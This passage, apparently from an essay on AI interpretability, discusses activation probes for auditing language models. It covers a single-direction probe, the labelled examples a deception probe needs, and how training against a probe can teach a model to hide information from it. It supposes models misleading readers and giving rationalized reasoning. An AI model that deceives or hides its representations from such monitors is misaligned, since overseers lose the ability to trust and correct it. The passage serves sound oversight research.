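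Tests on internal activations can catch some of those habits. Cox and colleagues use a probe that consists of a single direction and a similarity score, so anyone can redo its arithmetic. The probe doesn't rely on anything the model writes. A named concept layer like Steerling's builds similar readings into the model.

But a probe needs training examples with known labels. Cox and colleagues had them, because every model eventually gave a "yes" or a "no". To build a probe for deception, researchers need cases where they already know that a model was misleading its reader. Those will tend to be the cases easiest to catch, so a probe trained on them may miss subtler ones.

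Developers could also make a probe unreliable by training against it, as they can with written reasoning. A model rewarded for keeping the probe's score low may learn to represent the same information in a form the probe doesn't detect, so it is safer to use the probe only for auditing and keep it out of training. Suppose a probe strongly indicates "no" before the model starts writing, and the model's reasoning then concludes "no". The model may have found the question easy, so this doesn't prove the reasoning is a rationalization, but it gives the auditor a reason to ask the opposite question and check whether the reasoning concludes "no" again.
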